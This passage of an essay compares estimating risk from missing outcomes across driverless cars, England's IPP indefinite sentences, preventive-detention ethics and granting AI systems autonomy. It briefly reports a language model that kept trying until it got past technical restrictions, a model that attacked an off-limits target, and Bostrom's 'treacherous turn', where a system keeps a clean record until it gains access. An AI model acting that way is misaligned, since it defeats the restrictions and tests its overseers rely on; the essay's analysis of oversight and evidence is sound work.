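Here n is the number of miles in the new conditions, and k is a number the insurer sets higher the more it trusts the earlier estimate. Suppose a driverless fleet enters a new city and has two injury crashes in 2 million miles, or one per million. With k at 8 million miles, Z is 0.2. If the insurer starts from Waymo's record elsewhere, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the estimate is 0.74. If it assumes none of that record applies and starts from the human rate of 3.77, the estimate is 3.2. The early estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a judgement about whether the old record applies. After 72 million miles at the same crash rate, the two estimates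 would be 0.97 and 1.28.

The assumption can fail badly for language models. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, so years of use would have made such restrictions look effective. The long-running model kept trying until it found a way past them. That persistence also made it useful, so the same improvement that justified giving it more autonomy made the old record misleading. An older model's record can also be too pessimistic, as when GPT-6 Astra left alone the off-limits target that its predecessor had often attacked.

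For its 2020 analysis, Waymo replayed the 2019 takeovers with its 2019 software rather than its newest version. The newest version would probably have had fewer simulated contacts, but it had benefited from lessons learned in those same events, so success on them would have shown little about new ones. OpenAI's replay of its model's past failures is open to this objection, since the company had used observed failures to build the new tests and safeguards.

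### Disasters that small steps may not show

Small steps limit the damage from a failure, but they also limit how much anyone can learn about rare failures. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions. If none had ended in disaster, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the disaster rate at about one in 133,000 sessions. At that rate, a service handling a million sessions a day could have seven or eight disasters daily.

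The true limit may be looser, because the rule assumes independent trials. Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as a city-wide power cut, could affect all of them within the same hour. Millions of miles driven on ordinary days would not have tested for it. Some disasters might also require access that the early steps don't provide, and a system planning Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would have a clean record until it had that access.

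Safety engineers often use minor failures to estimate the risk of major ones, which is another case of substituting an outcome that everyone can see. These estimates can be far off. On the streets where Waymo's cars drive, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every one with a serious injury. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, so the human ratio would predict about ten serious ones, but they had three. The ratio overstated the danger of Waymo's cars, but the same method would understate the danger of a system that makes few small mistakes and an occasional enormous one.

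## Who must prove safety when the record is missing

Every method of filling in missing outcomes leaves a court knowing almost nothing about some people, and the court must still decide whether to hold them. Its decision depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who has to prove what.

The analysis of the Dane County trial used a number l for the cost of a needless detention relative to a failure. With the same l, holding a group of people costs less than releasing them only if their failure rate q is high enough:

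q > l ÷ (1 + l)

If a failure is one and a half times as bad as a needless detention, l is two thirds and the threshold is 40 per cent. A court that knows only a range for q needs another rule when that range includes the threshold. It can detain people unless the evidence shows that q is below 40 per cent, or release them unless the evidence shows that q is above it.

| Group in the imaginary court | Failure rate if released | Hold unless shown to be safe | Release unless shown to be dangerous |
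| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 600 people judges release now | 20% | Release | Release |
| The 150 detained people with three or more arrests | 30–60% | Hold | Release |
| The 100 people no judge releases | 0–100% | Hold | Release |

The second row assumes that the detained people are between one and two times as likely to fail as released people with similar files. The third row makes no assumption about their failure rate, which could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Any threshold falls inside that range, so changing l doesn't help, and the decision depends only on who bears the burden of proof.

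### Prisoners who had to show they were safe

In April 2005 England and Wales introduced imprisonment for public protection (IPP), a sentence with no end date. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the judge set a minimum term, called the tariff, as punishment. After that, the prisoner could leave only if the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him.

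At sentencing, the law also required the judge to assume that a defendant with an earlier conviction of a relevant kind was dangerous, unless that would be unreasonable. If the judge found him dangerous, the sentence was mandatory. Many of the offences were not especially serious, and in the first year 70 per cent of the tariffs were three years or less.

Ministers had expected the sentence to cost nothing extra. By March 2007, 8,977 prisoners were serving life or similar indefinite sentences, up from 5,807 two years earlier, and a senior official thought the prison service could manage about 6,500 satisfactorily. The Parole Board wanted to see that prisoners had completed courses on problems such as anger and drug use, but most people with short tariffs were in local prisons that offered few of these courses.

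Nicholas Wells was 22 when he received the sentence in November 2005 for trying to rob a taxi driver. His tariff was 12 months, less 58 days he had already spent in custody. His prison recommended four courses but could provide none. The Parole Board heard his case in May 2007, almost eight months after his tariff ended. It accepted that the lack of courses was not his fault, but told him that he was "unable to demonstrate any reduction in risk". In effect, it assumed that his risk had not changed since he was sentenced.

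The shortage also damaged the evidence the board did have. Wells had broken prison rules, and the board mentioned this in its decision. Lord Justice Moses, who later heard his case in the High Court, wrote that the lack of courses had no doubt aggravated the frustration behind this behaviour.

Wells reached a prison with the right courses 21 months after his tariff ended, and finished them within nine months of arriving. He left prison at the end of December 2009, and the authorities recalled him eight weeks later for breaching the conditions of his release. Another prisoner, Brett James, had not taken the main courses recommended for him when the board released him in March 2008, a decision it called exceptional. He was living in Wakefield when the European court ruled on his case. Two cases can't show whether the courses made anyone safer. A completed course, like a clean prison record,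 is only a substitute for the outcome the board wanted to predict.

### What judges made of the missing evidence

English judges disagreed about what should happen when the state had failed to provide the means of proving that a prisoner was safe. In July 2007 Lord Justice Laws ruled that nobody could presume a prisoner was still dangerous after his minimum term merely because he had been dangerous when sentenced. Without a current assessment, the detention was unlawful.

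The Court of Appeal rejected that conclusion in February 2008. Parliament had said the board must be satisfied before it released anyone, so the detention remained lawful. But the court also found the minister responsible had broken a public duty by bringing in the sentence without the resources to run it. Prisoners depended largely on the minister for the chance to become safe and to show it.

Moses proposed a middle position. If the board could tell that a prisoner was still dangerous, he had to stay, even if the state had denied him the chance to change. If the lack of courses meant that nobody could tell either way, his detention was no longer justified. Moses decided that this second condition did not apply to Wells or to a third prisoner, Jeffrey Lee, whose tariff was nine months. He called Lee a model prisoner and saw ample material to suggest that he was no longer a danger. But a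 trainee psychologist had rated Lee's risk of domestic violence as medium to high, and Moses took that as enough to show that Lee could be assessed. This test is hard for a prisoner to meet if an old record and one opinion count as enough evidence to assess him.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled against all three men in 2009. In September 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the state had violated their right to liberty. The court accepted that their detention followed from their convictions and complied with English law, so the case depended on whether the detention was arbitrary. Because the law had assumed the men were dangerous and left judges no other sentence, the court thought it especially important that the detention serve its stated aim.

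The government argued that rehabilitation was not part of that aim. The court pointed to a minister's statement to Parliament and the prison service's policy of giving such prisoners every opportunity to show that they were safe when their tariffs ended. It concluded that when public protection is the only reason for holding someone, the person must have "a real opportunity for rehabilitation". Barnes reports in *IPP ruling* that the judges also found, by six votes to one, no breach of the right to have a court decide quickly whether detention is legal.

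James received €3,000 in damages, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Indeterminate sentences are a breach of human rights under Article 5(1) ECHR* (2012). The New Law Journal's *IPP sentence ruling* (2012) reported that the decision could affect more than 6,000 prisoners. The decision required the state to give them a way to produce evidence, but it did not reverse the burden of proof. A prisoner who had taken every course still had to satisfy the board, and the state could keep holding him if he did not.

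Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. At the end of 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice, about 1,000 of them had never been released, and more than 1,500 others were back in prison after a recall. In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee recommended that courts resentence everyone still serving the sentence, replacing it with a term based on the offence. Most could then have left without proving they were safe. Ministers refused because resentencing would free people whom the Parole Board had not found safe.

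The state has been more willing to shift the burden of proof for people who already have a record of living outside prison. The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 introduced a presumption that supervision of a released IPP prisoner ends three years after first release, but this can't benefit someone who has never been released.

### Arguments about mistakes that nobody can count

These cases were about whether prisoners had a fair chance to prove they were safe. Writers on punishment had long asked whether the state may hold people based on a prediction at all, when some of them would do no harm if released.

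In his 1972 article, von Hirsch imagined the best possible version of such a system. The law would define dangerousness precisely, researchers would keep testing the predictions, and people would be held in comfortable conditions after finishing their punishment. Even then, he objected, confining someone wrongly predicted to be dangerous is like convicting an innocent person. Criminal courts don't lower their standard of proof because a lower one would convict more guilty people than innocent ones. He thought the state likewise had no right to trade the liberty of harmless people for public safety.

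Criminal courts also convict some innocent people, so this objection depends on how often each kind of error occurs. Von Hirsch assumed that prediction would wrongly confine substantially more people than trials wrongly convict. His main figure, eight false positives for each correct prediction, came from a study of young offenders in California, of whom 2.4 per cent were recommitted for violence within 15 months of parole. All of them had been released, so the ratio may not hold for people whom officials refuse to release. He also acknowledged that there was little evidence on the rate of wrongful convictions. Neither kind of error can be counted for a group that was never released.

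His second argument would hold even if the predictions were almost always right. In that case, the state would have no reason to limit confinement to people with convictions, and could lock up anyone it expected to commit a serious crime. Von Hirsch thought this unacceptable because people should be able to know in advance what will get them confined, and to choose to avoid it. A government could also distort the predictions to confine people for political or racial reasons. Both objections still apply to people with past convictions who have already served their punishment.

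This argument holds despite the selective labels problem because it assumes the state has the best evidence it could ever have. But under this argument, the state must also release a person who has served his sentence even if he will almost certainly kill someone. Many people who accept the argument for a robber will hesitate to accept it in this case.

Miller and Morris (1987), in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, argue that prediction should never justify more punishment than a person deserves for the offence. Within that limit, they would let a judge give a longer sentence to a more dangerous offender, but only if reliable evidence shows that his group is substantially more violent than people with similar crimes and records. They assume that even the best methods wrongly flag two people for every one they flag correctly, and they consider this good enough for such decisions.

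Miller and Morris deny that those two people are simply innocent. They compare them to the unexploded bombs that workers kept finding in London after the Second World War. Very few went off when moved, but that did not make the others harmless. For Miller and Morris, dangerousness is a condition that a person shares with a group, and a prediction can describe it correctly even if the person never hurts anyone.

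The analogy assumes that nearly all the bombs could have exploded, which an engineer can check by opening some of them. Researchers can estimate how dangerous a group of people is only from how often its members are violent when free. They have no such rate for a group that was never released, so the state can't meet Miller and Morris's demand for reliable evidence. Their limit on punishment would also have ended most IPP detention at about the end of the tariff, since the judge set the tariff to match the punishment deserved.

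However, they exempt the people for whom the evidence is thinnest. They say that a few individuals are so disturbed and violent that nobody considers releasing them, and that their future crimes are too obvious to need study. Their example is a murderer who, when asked before sentencing whether he had anything to say, promised to kill the prosecutor, the judge, every witness and every juror. That is strong evidence about one man, but it doesn't support the same confidence about a whole category of offender. New York's officials had also been confident about the patients who were later moved under the Baxstrom ruling.

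*Dangerous Mistakes*, an article in the British Journal of Psychiatry, objects that critics of preventive detention count mistakes without considering how serious they are. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks two false positives for one correct prediction are enough to condemn the practice, since holding three people for a month to prevent a murder is very different from holding them for ten years to prevent a punch.

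But a weight is useful only with a count to apply it to, and nobody has that count for a group that was never released. Someone who thinks preventing one murder justifies any number of needless detentions doesn't need the count, because l and the threshold are both zero for that person. By that standard, the state could confine everyone, since everyone has some chance of killing.

Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, asks who should bear the risk of error. She borrows an example in which 25 identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with a guard. A distant witness sees one of them hide while the other 24 kill the guard. Any prisoner picked from the yard has a 96 per cent chance of being guilty, but she argues that this would not justify convicting him, because the figure is not evidence about him in particular. A risk score has the same weakness, since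 it measures only how often similar people reoffended.

Some writers argue that preventive detention isn't punishment, so the state may balance a risky person's interests against everyone else's. Meyerson thinks this exaggerates the difference between detention and punishment, because the person loses much the same liberty either way. She concludes that the community should bear most of the risk of error, as it does in criminal trials.

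Her main argument assumes that the statistics are sound. Where experts only claim to know the risks, she sees little justification for mistakenly depriving people of liberty. For a group that has never been released, this means the state must either prove that people are dangerous or release them, unless it has specific evidence about an individual. Of the arguments here that allow prediction at all, hers is best suited to missing outcomes, because it doesn't depend on the number of false positives. The harm would fall on the victims of released people who do turn out to be dangerous, and nobody can say in advance how great it would be.

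### Whether AI systems are owed a chance to earn autonomy

People have a right to liberty, so the state must justify taking it away. An AI system starts with no autonomy, and most people see no need to justify that. So it seems natural that whoever wants to give a system autonomy should have to prove it is safe. People disagree about whether such proof could ever be enough and whether anyone owes the system a chance to provide it.

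Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors take the most restrictive view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank AI agents by how much control people give up. The highest level is fully autonomous systems, which can write and run their own code without limits set in advance. They find benefits and risks at every level, but argue that the risks to people grow as people give up control, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

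On this view nobody has to produce evidence for full autonomy, because no record could justify it. Like a law that bars bail for everyone facing a certain charge, the ban would prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that could show it was mistaken. Its supporters can answer that a failure at that level might be irreversible, in which case a trial would be too dangerous however informative it was. Because the ban covers only full autonomy, systems can still build a record at lower levels. That record could help people judge the level just below full autonomy, but it would never lift the ban.

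In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants its AI models to have, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority, for now, to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. It does so because training is imperfect, and a model could have harmful values without knowing it. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that nobody could take back a much larger step that calls for extreme caution.

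This divides the work of producing evidence. Claude has to behave in a way that people can trust given what they can observe, and Anthropic has to develop ways of establishing that trust. But the constitution doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough, and Anthropic both sets the condition and judges whether Claude has met it.

The British government was in a similar position with IPP prisoners, and conceded in court that making release depend on a course would be irrational if the state didn't make reasonable provision for the course. By the same reasoning, a developer that makes autonomy depend on trust should build tests that could justify trust, but this is difficult while models can recognise many tests.

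Fear of blame gives officials who decide whether to release people a reason to be too cautious. An AI company, however, earns money when its systems can do more work alone, so it may be tempted to accept weak evidence of safety. An outside body that judged the evidence would not have that temptation, though it might become as cautious as a parole board.

In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims consider what people might owe to AI systems themselves. Their concern depends on whether the systems have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Safety measures include constraining, watching and altering AI systems, which would raise ethical questions if done to a human being. Long, Sebo and Sims find a moderately strong tension between keeping AI safe for people and treating AI systems well, and they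 recommend looking for measures that serve both aims.

If a restricted system might have moral status, a needless restriction might wrong it, and l has to include that possible wrong. Suppose a failure would be 100 times as bad as needlessly restricting a system with moral status, and the chance that this system has moral status is one in ten. If we ignore the value of the work people lose, l is 0.001, and restriction is justified whenever the chance of failure is above about 0.1 per cent. So taking the system's interests seriously would not by itself require granting it autonomy.

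It would, however, give developers a duty to look for evidence, because each month of not knowing might prolong a wrong. The duty would resemble the one the European court placed on the British state, which had to give prisoners a real opportunity but didn't have to promise release. It might also be easier to fulfil. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A developer can run that many on copies of a model, although repeated runs of one model are not fully independent.

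How much a restriction harms a system may also depend on what the system wants, which developers influence through training. They could train a system to be content without autonomy, which might remove the harm. But that would be the kind of alteration that Long, Sebo and Sims question, and it would give the developer less reason to find out whether the system could safely have had more freedom.
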